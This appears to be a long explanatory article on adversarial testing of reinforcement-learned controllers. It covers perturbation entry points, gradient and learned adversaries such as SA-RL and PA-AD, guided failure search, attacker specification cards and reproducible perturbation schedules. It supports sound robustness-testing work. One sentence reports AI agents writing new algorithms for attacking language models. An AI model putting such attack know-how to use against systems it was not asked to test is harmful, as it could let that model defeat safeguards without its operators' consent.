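# Adversarial Testing of Learned Controllers: Red Teams, Perturbation Schedules and Matched Baselines

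## What is a learned controller, and where can a test disturb it?

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine's actuators, such as its motors, valves or switches. It gets its rules from a training procedure rather than from a programmer. A common procedure is reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that get higher rewards. Controllers of this kind operate four-legged walking robots, simulated cars and robot arms.

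Learned controllers can fail in ways that ordinary trials never reveal. In adversarial testing, a tester looks for these failures by deliberately changing what the controller reads, what it commands or how the machine responds. Each such change is called a perturbation. Often the test must check a developer's claim that a controller with an added robustness mechanism withstands perturbations better than a plain reward-trained one.

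### The closed loop

A pole balanced on a cart is the standard small example. In *Cart Pole*, from Gymnasium, a widely used collection of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, the controller receives four numbers at each step: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then pushes the cart left or right. The simulator computes how the cart and pole move, and the four new values become the controller's next readings. Each run, called an episode, starts with a reset and ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

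The sensor, controller, actuator and process form a closed loop. Åström and Murray (2008) point out in *Feedback Systems* that simple reasoning from cause to effect fails in such a loop because each part influences the others, so one has to analyse the loop as a whole.

Suppose that for a single step the angle sensor reports a lean to the right when the pole leans left. The controller pushes the cart right, and the pole tips further left. At the next step the sensor is correct again, but the pole now leans more and turns faster than it would have, and every later reading and push differs too. The controller may recover, or the pole may fall forty steps later. In contrast, when an image classifier labels a photograph of a dog as a cat, the mistake doesn't change the next photograph it receives.

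The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to its effect, because feedback corrects many large disturbances, while a small one at a bad moment can be fatal. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, found a clear example in a simulated F-16 whose ground-avoidance system rolls the wings level and then pulls up. Their search learned to increase the error in the reported roll angle just before the pull-up, which delayed the manoeuvre, and more simulated flights ended in a crash.

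### Return, expected and worst-case

The loop is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) defines this by sets of states $s$ and actions $a$, a rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability of each next state, a reward $r$ for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the present state and action contain everything needed to predict the next state. The controller is the policy, $\pi$, which assigns actions to states, and the return is the sum of rewards over an episode.

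Return varies from one episode to the next, so testers report its average. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a software library and benchmark for robustness methods, write the expected return over $T$ steps, without discounting, as

$$J(\pi;P)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

On the cart and pole, every step earns a reward of 1, so $J$ is the average number of steps before the episode ends, with a maximum of 500.

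For the worst case, replace the single rule $P$ by a set $\mathcal{P}$ of rules, say one for every pole between half and twice the normal length, and take the lowest expected return in the set:

$$J_{\text{wc}}(\pi)=\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J(\pi;P).$$

The same definition works for other sets of perturbations, such as all sensor errors below some limit. The worst-case score is an average under the worst perturbation, not the score of the worst single episode. A tester never tries the whole set, so the lowest score found can equal the true worst case but is usually above it. A less thorough search tends to make the controller look more robust than it is.

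### Points of entry

Chen and colleagues sort perturbations by where they enter the loop. One of their categories, corrupted reward, matters only in training or scoring, because a controller with frozen weights does not use its reward. The other five appear below, along with an opponent, which comes from the theory of multi-agent games.

| Point of entry | What the tester changes | On the cart and pole |
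|---|---|---|
| Observations | The readings that reach the controller | The angle sensor reads 2 degrees too high |
| Actions | The command, on its way to the process | One push in ten goes the wrong way |
| Dynamics | How the process responds to a given command | A heavier pole, or a gust of wind |
| Timing | When readings arrive or commands take effect | Each push lands two steps late |
| Task appearance | The look or layout of the scene | For a camera-based controller, dimmer light |
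| Opponent | The behaviour of another agent in the same environment | A second cart bumps the first |

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list delay, noise and drifting behaviour among the ordinary conditions of real systems. A test can also disturb the controller at several points at once. In a pedestrian-crossing test by Delecki and colleagues, the search controlled both the pedestrian's acceleration and the position that the car's sensors reported for the pedestrian.

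How much damage a perturbation does depends heavily on where it enters and on the task. When Chen and colleagues disturbed two of the strongest robust controllers in their library, delayed commands cut the score on a locomotion task by about two-thirds, because correcting a balancing gait too late leads to a fall. They also tested a vision-language-action model, a controller that works from camera images and written instructions, on fitting a battery into a computer mouse. It kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity and 33% under the heaviest image blur. By the benchmark's measure, that blur altered the images by only 13%, while a brightness change seven times as large had almost no effect on performance. A result for a "10% perturbation" therefore can't be interpreted until the tester says what the 10% is a percentage of.

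### False readings, true state

Observation attacks have the most developed theory. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The process is in a true state $s_t$. An attacker $\nu$ replaces it with a false reading $\tilde s_t=\nu(s_t)$, the controller acts on the false reading, and the process moves on from the true state:

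$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

An attacker with no limit could feed the controller nonsense, so the theory confines $\tilde s_t$ to a set of permitted readings around $s_t$. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the common choice, a ball of radius $\epsilon$ in the maximum norm:

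$$\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s)=\{x : \lVert s-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon\}.$$

This means no single reading may be off by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. On the cart and pole, $\epsilon=0.05$ would allow an error of 0.05 radians (nearly 3 degrees) in the angle and 0.05 units in the position. Those are very different disturbances, so the readings need a sensible common scale before one $\epsilon$ can apply to all of them.

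A test that disturbs only the controller's observations leaves the physics unchanged, so any harm comes from the controller's own commands. When a test changes the dynamics instead, the controller reads the true state but the process responds differently. An opponent's moves alter the true state directly.

For a controller with fixed weights, the worst attack has an exact definition. Zhang and colleagues show that the value $V(s)$, the discounted return to expect from state $s$ under the strongest attacker, satisfies

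$$V(s)=\min_{\tilde s\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward for the step. The minimum covers the future as well as the present. The best false reading may be one that does little harm now and leaves the pole in a bad position ten steps later. Repeated application of the formula converges to the right answer, so against a frozen controller the attacker faces an ordinary decision problem, open to reinforcement learning like any other. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) builds on this by alternating between the two sides, holding the controller fixed and then the attacker.

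Nominal performance, the score with nothing perturbed, can rank two controllers in the wrong order for a test under attack. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state example in which the policy that is optimal without an attacker receives no reward once the attacker misreports the states. A policy that acts at random is far from optimal without an attacker, but the attack doesn't affect it and it still collects some reward.

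One might hope to skip the search and compute a guarantee. Zhang and colleagues bound the loss of return by a constant times the largest shift in the controller's action probabilities that a permitted false reading can cause. Andam and colleagues report that the constant was wrong and prove a corrected version, which uses the average shift over the states the controller visits:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\le\frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\text{TV}}\right].$$

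Here $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the controller under the strongest attacker, and $D_{\text{TV}}$, the total variation distance, measures the shift on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is 20,000 and the return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the average shift is below 0.005. The bound is therefore useful for guiding training, where reducing the shift helps, but it is a poor substitute for attacking the controller.

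### Why random testing misses rare failures

The simplest test is to run the controller in conditions drawn at random from those the machine will meet, and count the failures. This works badly when failures are rare. If a controller fails with probability $p$ per episode, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^N$, or roughly $e^{-pN}$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, $N$ must be about $3/p$.

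In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, and the median controller fell once in 110,000 episodes. By the formula, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes to be reasonably sure of seeing a fall, more than the roughly 275,000 used in training. The problem would not have shown up in average return either. On the cart and pole, a complete failure once in 110,000 episodes would lower $J$ by less than 0.005 of a step.

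They searched for failures instead. They trained a second network to predict, from the starting conditions alone, how likely the controller was to fail. The final controller failed too rarely to provide examples, so they used failures from earlier versions that training had already produced, which failed more often. They then drew thousands of ordinary starting conditions, ran the controller from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the controller failed.

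| Median episodes to find one failure | Random testing | Guided search | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The humanoid search took 6 minutes of computing time, or 76 minutes including the predictor's training, instead of 77 hours. It used only starting conditions that the task itself generates, so the failures it found could also occur in normal operation. The method assumes, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, that early versions of the controller fail in ways related to the final one. Replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training was less reliable, and for one humanoid it found no failures.

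Later work has confirmed on other systems that random testing finds few failures. Delecki and colleagues balanced a pendulum with a hand-written controller that failed about twice in 100,000 runs under random torque. The pendulum never fell in a sample of 200 random runs, but 200 runs with learned disturbances included falls to both sides. He, Tian and colleagues call this scarcity a "curse of rarity" in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026). They say it also stalls training, because as a controller improves, random episodes give it fewer failures to learn from. They too train a model to identify risky scenarios. With specialist controllers trained on those scenarios, failure rates fell by 59–67% in locomotion and manipulation.

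### Three purposes of a test

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate searching for a failure from estimating how often failures happen. The search, which they call falsification, succeeds when it finds one sequence of disturbances that makes the system break its safety requirement. Anyone can confirm the failure by replaying the sequence, however the attacker found it, but a search that finds no failure proves much less.

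To estimate a failure rate, the tester also needs a model of how likely each disturbance is in real operation, and a search that covers every kind of failure, not just the easiest to find. The standard tool is importance sampling. The tester draws disturbances from a distribution $q$ that makes failures more likely, then weights each failure by $p/q$, where $p$ is the probability of the disturbance in real operation, to correct for the bias. With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 simulated humanoid episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The method provokes many failures by design, which is harmless in simulation, but *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that this may be dangerous when the failures are severe.

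Comparing two controllers is the most demanding use of a test. Uesato and colleagues tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid controllers saved at different points in training. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so there was no way to rank those 36. Guided search chose a controller more than three times as reliable as the one random testing chose. Chance can also hide a large true difference. If one controller falls once in 110,000 episodes, another falls half as often, and each is tested on 300,000 random episodes, the worse controller will show no more falls than the better one about a third of the time.

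Running more episodes fixes that problem but does not correct an uneven search. Comparing two controllers requires an attacker that is equally good at finding the weaknesses of both, though finding a failure or measuring one controller's failure rate does not. The humanoid search would easily violate this requirement. Its predictor learns from a controller's earlier versions, so a rival supplied without its training history would face a weaker attacker and look safer for that reason alone.

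## Who should the attackers be, and how is each one specified?

A controller's score under attack depends heavily on the attack. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward, an ordinary reward-trained controller scores about 3,167 when nothing disturbs it. Published attacks, all with the same perturbation budget, reduce that score to between 2,234 and 160. A claim that a controller withstands attack therefore means little unless the tester names the attacker. Attackers differ mostly in what they optimise and what they may see of the controller.

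### Random noise and gradient attacks

The weakest attacker adds random noise to each reading, usually drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. It needs no knowledge of the controller, and its effect is mild because independent errors mostly cancel. Suppose a command depends equally on $d$ readings. Errors that all push the command the same way shift it by $d\epsilon$, while random errors of the same maximum size typically shift it by $\epsilon\sqrt{d/3}$. Random noise therefore understates the largest possible shift by a factor of nearly 6 for Hopper's 11 readings, and 18 for the 111 readings of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

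A gradient attack finds errors that push the same way. Anyone who holds the network's weights can compute how a small change in each reading would alter its output. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which researchers devised to fool image classifiers, then moves every reading by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$\tilde s=s+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_s L(s)\right).$$

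The loss $L$ measures how wrong the output is. A photograph comes with a correct label, but nobody has labelled the correct command for every position of a robot. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing reinforcement-learned controllers, describes how Huang and colleagues dealt with this in 2017 by assuming that the controller's own preferred action is correct. $L$ then grows as the controller becomes less likely to choose that action.

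A single step works perfectly only if the output changes in proportion to the readings. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$s^{k+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s)}\left(s^k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla L(s^k)\right)\right),\qquad s^0=s.$$

Here $\Pi$ clips every reading back into its permitted range. On the video game Pong, Zhang and colleagues needed only ten such steps per frame, with pixel changes of at most 1/255 of the full range, to make a controller that had won every point lose them all. They also attacked their most robust game controllers with 50 steps instead of ten and found no further loss. Adding steps is an easy way to check whether a search has run long enough, though it can't rule out a better attack of another kind.

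FGSM and PGD are ways of searching, and the tester can give them any objective. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, also from Zhang and colleagues, looks for the false reading that changes the command most. If the controller draws its commands from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and fixed covariance $\Sigma$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\tilde s\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s)}\;\left(\mu(s)-\mu(\tilde s)\right)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\left(\mu(s)-\mu(\tilde s)\right).$$

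A plain gradient search that starts at the true reading never moves, because the difference and its gradient are both zero there. Every controller would therefore appear perfectly robust. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding random noise to every step.

### Attacks aimed at the return

A small change in the command can do more harm than a large one. A humanoid may survive a violent swing of the arm but fall after a slight change at the ankle. Critic-based attacks therefore choose false readings by their predicted effect on the return. Many training methods produce a critic $Q(s,a)$, a second network that predicts the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. The attacker looks for the false reading $\tilde s$ that minimises $Q(s,\pi(\tilde s))$. The first argument is still the true state $s$ because the command acts on that state.

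This fails for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard training method behind most of the results below. PPO learns only $V(s)$, a prediction of the return from a state. Minimising $V(\tilde s)$ finds a reading that describes a bad state, but the controller may well respond to that reading with a good command. Suppose the pole on the cart leans slightly right and the attacker reports that it leans far right. The reported state has a low value, but the controller pushes right, which is also the correct response to the real lean.

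Robust Sarsa avoids the problem by training a new critic for the frozen controller, whatever critic the developer used. From recorded runs of the controller, Zhang and colleagues fit $Q$ by minimising

$$\sum_i\left[r_i+\gamma Q(s_i',a_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)\right]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\left[Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\right]^2 .$$

The first sum trains the critic in the usual way, to make its current prediction match the reward just received plus its discounted prediction one step later. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises predictions that jump when the action changes within a small set $B(a_i)$, because such jumps would send the gradient search in useless directions.

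Even a perfect critic of this sort is limited, because it predicts the return as if the attack ended after the current step. The learned adversary from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, which later work calls SA-RL, accounts for later steps of the attack. It is a second network, trained on the negative of the controller's reward to choose which errors to add within the budget. On Ant and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Robust Sarsa made the robot stop moving, while the learned adversary made it run backwards, for a negative return.

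SA-RL has to choose an error for every reading, and that gets hard when there are many. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, split the work in a method called PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director). A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, looks at the true state and picks a command $\hat a$ that it wants the controller to give. An "actor", which is only a gradient search, finds the permitted reading that brings the controller closest to it:

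$$\tilde s=\arg\min_{x\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s)}\lVert\pi(x)-\hat a\rVert .$$

On Ant, PA-AD's director learns to choose eight motor commands, while SA-RL has to choose an error for each of 111 observation values. The difference in the number of choices is far larger with camera images. On Pong, with a tiny perturbation budget and equal training, the controller still scored 20 out of a possible 21 under SA-RL's attack, but −21 under PA-AD's. However, PA-AD's actor needs the controller's weights.

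### The Hopper ladder

The table shows average returns on Hopper over 50 episodes, with $\epsilon=0.075$. The PA-AD scores come from Sun and colleagues, and the rest come from the paper that introduced SA-RL. All the scores date from 2021 and are no longer current, but later attackers build on the same ideas. SA-PPO is PPO with an added training penalty on commands that change under false readings.

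| Attack | What it optimises | What it needs | Plain PPO | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3,167 | 3,705 |
| Snooping | MAD, computed on an imitation of the controller | Recorded readings and commands | 2,234 | 2,509 |
| Random noise | Nothing | Nothing | 2,101 | 2,710 |
| Critic-based | Predicted value of the false reading | Weights and critic | 1,464 | 3,789 |
| MAD | Change in the command | Weights | 1,410 | 2,652 |
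| Robust Sarsa | Return predicted by a new critic | Weights and recorded runs | 794 | 1,130 |
| SA-RL | Return over the whole episode | Permission to run the controller | 636 | 1,076 |
| PA-AD | Return over the whole episode | Weights and permission to run the controller | 160 | 856 |

SA-PPO loses 71% of its return under SA-RL, but a tester who ran only the critic-based attack and random noise would conclude that it loses about a quarter at worst. Under the critic-based attack, it scored higher than with no attack. The benefit of the robustness penalty also depends on the attacker. SA-PPO beats plain PPO by 2,325 points under the critic-based attack and by 440 under SA-RL.

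A weak attacker can even put controllers in the wrong order. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, displaced the true state of a simulated machine slightly and counted how often the run then broke a safety limit. They chose the displacements either at random or by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial. Bayesian optimisation produced more violations for all 20 controllers. For three Hopper controllers, each from a different training method, it also reversed the ranking:

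| Training method | Violations, random search | Violations, Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.41% | 5.27% |
| A2C | 1.29% | 2.18% |
| TRPO | 1.71% | 1.97% |

Someone choosing a controller from the first column would have picked the one that failed most often under the better search. These percentages aren't failure rates in normal operation.

### What the attacker may see

The usual division of attackers into white-box, with access to the controller's weights, and black-box, without it, is too coarse. SA-RL counts as black-box, yet it runs the controller through many training episodes, which an outsider facing a deployed robot could not do. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists six requirements separately: the controller's gradients, its critic, freedom to query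 it, a written safety specification, recorded demonstrations, and practice in the task environment.

Access to the target's internals mainly speeds up an attacker's training, and also makes the attacker somewhat stronger. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained opponents in a simulated football game. Those that could see the target's internal activations did as well after 5 million steps as the others did after 50 million, and they finished stronger. Casper and colleagues also argue that white-box methods help the people fixing a controller more than the people trying to break it, because developers normally have the weights and outside attackers normally don't. White-box access is therefore the sensible default for a robustness comparison. A black-box attacker should still run beside it, because a controller's gradients can mislead a search without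 the controller being any more robust.

Fan and colleagues show that an attacker can work with little information. Their targets are safe-reinforcement-learning controllers, which maximise reward subject to a limit on safety violations such as speeding or leaving a corridor. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a matching environment to practise in. It never queries the target and has no weights, critic or safety labels.

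From these it builds three models. A score $\hat c$ learns to separate the states in the recordings (labelled −1) from the states that the attacker's own practice controller visits (labelled +1), so a high score means "unlike safe behaviour". The practice controller $\hat\pi$ improves in alternation with the score and then serves as a stand-in for the target. A third model, $f$, learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the present one and the command. At every control step the attacker solves

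$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\hat c\left(f\left(o,\hat\pi(o+\delta)\right)\right)$$

with 25 PGD steps, and passes $o+\delta$ to the real controller. In words, it looks for the false observation that would make the stand-in do something whose predicted result looks unsafe, and relies on the real controller making a similar mistake.

The method did more damage than random perturbations in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. In 7 of those 12, it also beat attacks that used the target's own critics. Replacing $\hat c$ with scores trained on shuffled labels weakened the attack on all four tasks where Fan and colleagues tried it, so what $\hat c$ learned about safety adds to the damage beyond the effect of disturbance alone. Across 11 pairs of controllers, recordings of a different controller for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the target (median damage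 ratio 1.03). A developer therefore can't rely on keeping the weights secret if recordings of any safe controller for the task are in circulation. The method assumes a practice environment that matches the real task, and Fan and colleagues did not test transfer to different dynamics.

### People and language models as attackers

No human tester can choose false values for 111 readings at every control step, but people still decide what counts as failure and which disturbances are plausible. Xiong and colleagues, for example, had the user divide all states into safe and unsafe, and turned the division into a number that the search could minimise, such as the height of a robot's centre of mass above a threshold. To set the budget for the robot tasks, they started at 0.001 and raised it in steps of 0.0005 until random displacements broke every available controller for that robot at least once.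 This rule reflects a human judgement about fairness, and another team could reasonably have chosen a different one.

People also find routes into a system that automated attackers miss, because an automated attacker searches only the channel someone has set up for it. Casper and colleagues give the example of a Tencent laboratory that red-teamed Tesla's Autopilot driving system in 2019.

Language models now do some of the work that used to require an engineer's understanding of the machine. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a language model to search for inputs that make simulated control systems violate a written requirement. One requirement for a car with automatic transmission is that its speed stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The margin is 120 minus the peak speed, so a negative margin is a violation.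 Full throttle only at the start gives a peak of 119.6, just within the limit, while full throttle throughout gives 120.2 and violates the requirement.

In each round the model receives the earlier inputs with their margins, the signal names, the recorded outputs, and the moment at which the system came closest to failing. It proposes one new input, which a simulator runs. The method needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools on 14 of 21 requirements. On six it typically succeeded at the first attempt, which a numerical optimiser could do only by luck because it has no information before its first trial. Signal names such as "throttle" and "speed" help the model choose a first input, as they would help an engineer. The benchmark systems are public and may have been in the model's training data, so a private system would be a harder test. Still, the method needs only a simulator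 and a written requirement, which a tester with a learned controller usually has.

Language models can also design an attacker's training. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, had one model write reward functions for an opponent and another pick the best after short trials. For simulated sumo wrestlers, the rewards included a bonus for unbalancing the victim. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote new algorithms for attacking language models. These algorithms beat all of the more than 30 existing methods under a fixed computing budget. The procedure doesn't require the target to be a language model. An attacker that an agent rewrites after every run has no fixed definition, so the tester has to freeze its code and give it a version number before comparing controllers.

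### A specification card

An attacker's name doesn't fully specify it. Zhang and colleagues and the later paper *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* both report an unattacked score of 3,167 for plain PPO on Hopper and use the same budget. Under "random" noise, however, the controller scores 2,915 in the earlier paper and 2,101 in the later one. Each score is an average over 50 episodes, so chance can hardly explain the 814-point gap. The noise, the controller or the set-up must have differed in some way that the word "random" doesn't specify.

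Jiang and colleagues state their attacker's goal, knowledge and capability under separate headings. A card that others can work from needs these entries and a few more. The right-hand column shows a completed card for SA-RL as its inventors ran it on Hopper.

| Entry | What belongs there | SA-RL on Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | A label that changes whenever the method does | SA-RL, original 2021 version |
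| Goal | The exact quantity the attacker pushes up or down | Lowest expected return per episode |
| Knowledge | What it holds in advance: weights, critic, recordings, equations of motion | None of these |
| Access | What it may observe, run and change | Observes true state and reward; runs the controller in the simulator; changes the readings only |
| Budget | Size, norm, scale and number of steps | 0.075 in the maximum norm, on normalised readings, at every step |
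| Search effort | Candidates, settings and simulator steps | 100–200 adversaries per controller, over a grid of learning rates and exploration settings |
| Stopping rule | When the search ends and which result counts | Every setting in the grid has run; the lowest average over 50 episodes counts |
| Code | Repository and exact revision | Public repository, ATLA_robust_RL |

A card for a new test should also give the number of simulator steps used to produce each adversary, since 100 adversaries could take anywhere from an hour to a month.

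The goal needs precise wording because an attacker that minimises return is different from one that maximises safety violations, even if their code differs by only one line. On a driving task, the attack by Fan and colleagues increased violations but left return almost unchanged, so describing it on a card as "degrades performance" would be wrong.

The stopping rule can also distort the score, because picking the lowest of many averages favours an adversary whose episodes happened to go badly for the controller. If 150 equally strong adversaries each ran 50 episodes, and returns varied with a standard deviation of 500 points, the lowest average would fall nearly 200 points below the true one. Running the winning adversary again on fresh episodes removes this error and takes little extra computation.

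### One strong attacker or a varied team?

Image classification has a standard set of attackers called AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It consists of four attacks with preset settings, three that use gradients and one that doesn't. A classifier gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four. Nobody has to tune the attacks, so results from different laboratories are comparable.

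The nearest equivalent for controllers is the practice in the SA-RL paper, which attacks each controller in six ways and reports the lowest score. It resembles AutoAttack less than it seems to. The two strongest of the six have to learn about each controller afresh, and they depend on settings that the tester must search over. The averaging differs as well. AutoAttack takes the worst result for each image and then averages over images, while the controller test averages over episodes and then takes the worst attack. With $R_k$ for the return under attack $k$,

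$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_k R_k\right]\le\min_k\mathbb{E}\left[R_k\right],$$

so copying AutoAttack's order would give lower scores. It would also count bad luck as vulnerability, because a controller's return varies between episodes even under the same attack. For controllers, averaging first is the better choice.

The case for using a single strong attacker rests on theory. Sun and colleagues prove that an exact solution to PA-AD's problem does at least as much damage as any other observation attack within the budget, and SA-RL's problem has the same property. An attacker that solved either problem exactly would make the others redundant, and their computing time would be better spent on it. The scores in the SA-RL paper partly support this. Across 28 controllers on four robots, random noise, Snooping, MAD and the critic-based attack never produced the lowest score.

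But training doesn't find exact solutions. On 5 of the same 28 controllers, Robust Sarsa did more damage than SA-RL, although SA-RL is optimal in theory. Four of those five had been trained against a learned adversary. A tester most needs a second attack method in such cases, because the developer's robustness method and the tester's learned attack share the same design.

Sun and colleagues' own results contain a sharper example. On Hopper they compared a controller trained against PA-AD with an earlier one trained against an SA-RL adversary:

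| Attack on Hopper | Trained against SA-RL | Trained against PA-AD |
|---|---|---|
| SA-RL | 1,772 | 1,529 |
| PA-AD | 1,232 | 2,521 |
| Lower of the two | 1,232 | 1,529 |

Each controller looks better under the attack it trained against. A tester who used only PA-AD would report that the second controller is twice as robust as the first, while one who used only SA-RL would rank it below the first. A tester who used both would report an advantage of about 24% for the second controller.

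More recent work supports the same conclusion for controllers that act through a learned model of the world. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four such controllers on 20 tasks, combining single-step and multi-step gradient searches with five objectives. Attacks on the controller's value estimates or its internal picture of the scene could do as much damage as attacks on its choice of action. A red team made up only of MAD variants would have missed the first two kinds. *ARB4WM* also describes WMAttack, which uses an automated search to choose the attack, step count and restarts, and finds stronger combinations than hand-picked ones.

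A varied team is therefore worth the resources it takes, provided that its members differ in what they optimise and what they need, and that the controller is judged by its lowest score. Sun and colleagues also report the average across attacks, but an average gives a controller credit for surviving weak ones. On Ant, SA-PPO averages 2,855 over five attacks and scores −1,296 under the worst of them.

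The red team should keep random noise, even though it is almost never the strongest attack, because comparing other attacks against it exposes the ones that don't work. On Hopper, SA-PPO scored 3,789 points under the critic-based attack but only 2,710 under random noise. An attack that does less harm than noise provides no information about the controller and needs to be fixed before anyone uses its score.

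## How is a perturbation schedule written so that others can repeat it?

A perturbation schedule is a written rule for a disturbance that a tester plans in advance. It should be as exact as the description of an attacker, so that another laboratory with the same simulator can reproduce the disturbance. "Weaker motors" is too vague because it could mean motors that start the episode at 80% strength, lose strength gradually, or weaken and recover every few seconds.

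### Seven entries

RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, specifies each perturbation with seven entries, one of them optional. The table shows these entries for two of the library's named configurations of Hopper, the one-legged robot.

| Entry | What it settles | gear_ramp_0.8 | push_60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the disturbance enters the loop | Dynamics | Dynamics |
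| Factor | Which quantity changes | Actuator gear | Force on the torso |
| Mode | How the program produces the change | Non-stationary | Non-stationary |
| Magnitude | How far the quantity moves from normal | Down to 0.8 of normal | 60 newtons |
| Resampling rule | When the program draws a new value | Never | A new direction for every push |
| Schedule (optional) | How the strength varies over time | A straight line from 1.0 to 0.8 over 1,000 steps | 12 steps in every 250 |
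| Seed | Where the random draws start | No random draws | Fixes the directions |

Actuator gear is the factor that turns a command into force at the joint, so at 0.8 the motors have four-fifths of their normal strength. The configuration gear_static_0.8 holds the gear at 0.8 for the whole episode, and gear_sine_p500 cycles it between 0.8 and 1.2 every 500 steps. Other modes draw values from a distribution, apply one set value, or compute a perturbation against the controller.

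A schedule written in steps should also state the control rate or give its times in seconds, because the length of a step varies between environments. Hopper receives a command every 8 milliseconds, so a 500-step cycle lasts 4 seconds and each push in push_60 lasts about a tenth of a second. The library's humanoid receives a command every 20 milliseconds, so the same 500 steps would take 10 seconds.

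The short names can't replace the full entries. Three observation configurations have names ending in 0.10, and the number means something different in each. In obs_uni_0.10, no error exceeds 0.10. In obs_gauss_0.10, the number is a standard deviation, so about a third of the errors are larger than 0.10. In obs_rel_0.10, the program multiplies 0.10 by each reading's usual spread, so readings that normally vary more get larger errors.

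The resampling rule can matter more than the magnitude. Suppose a sensor error has a standard deviation of 0.10. If the program draws a new error at every step, the average error over 1,000 steps will typically be about 0.003. If it draws once and holds the value, the average error is typically 0.10, and the controller acts on a biased reading for the whole episode.

The schedule must also state whether a perturbation is applied before or after the simulator clips commands to the actuator's range, because controllers often issue commands beyond it. Suppose the limit is 1 and the controller commands 1.5. An opposing perturbation of 0.2 before clipping reduces the command to 1.3, which the simulator still clips to 1, so the action doesn't change. An opposing perturbation of only 0.1 after clipping reduces the action to 0.9. RobustRLlib has a configuration that perturbs before clipping, cmd_oppose_0.20,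 and one that perturbs after, act_oppose_0.10. For a controller that often commands full power, cmd_oppose_0.20 can be the weaker disturbance despite its larger number.

### Numbered faults, weather files and schedulers

Process engineers standardised their disturbances long before reinforcement learning became common. In 1993 James Downs and Ernest Vogel, of the Eastman chemical company, published a simulated chemical plant, now known as the Tennessee Eastman problem, with 20 numbered disturbances. Number 4 is a sudden change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, number 11 is random variation in the same temperature, number 13 is a slow drift in the reaction kinetics, and number 14 is a sticking valve. Downs and Vogel did not explain the last five. Each number specifies the disturbance's source, factor and general shape, but the user decides when to switch it on, so two studies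 of disturbance 4 can differ in timing.

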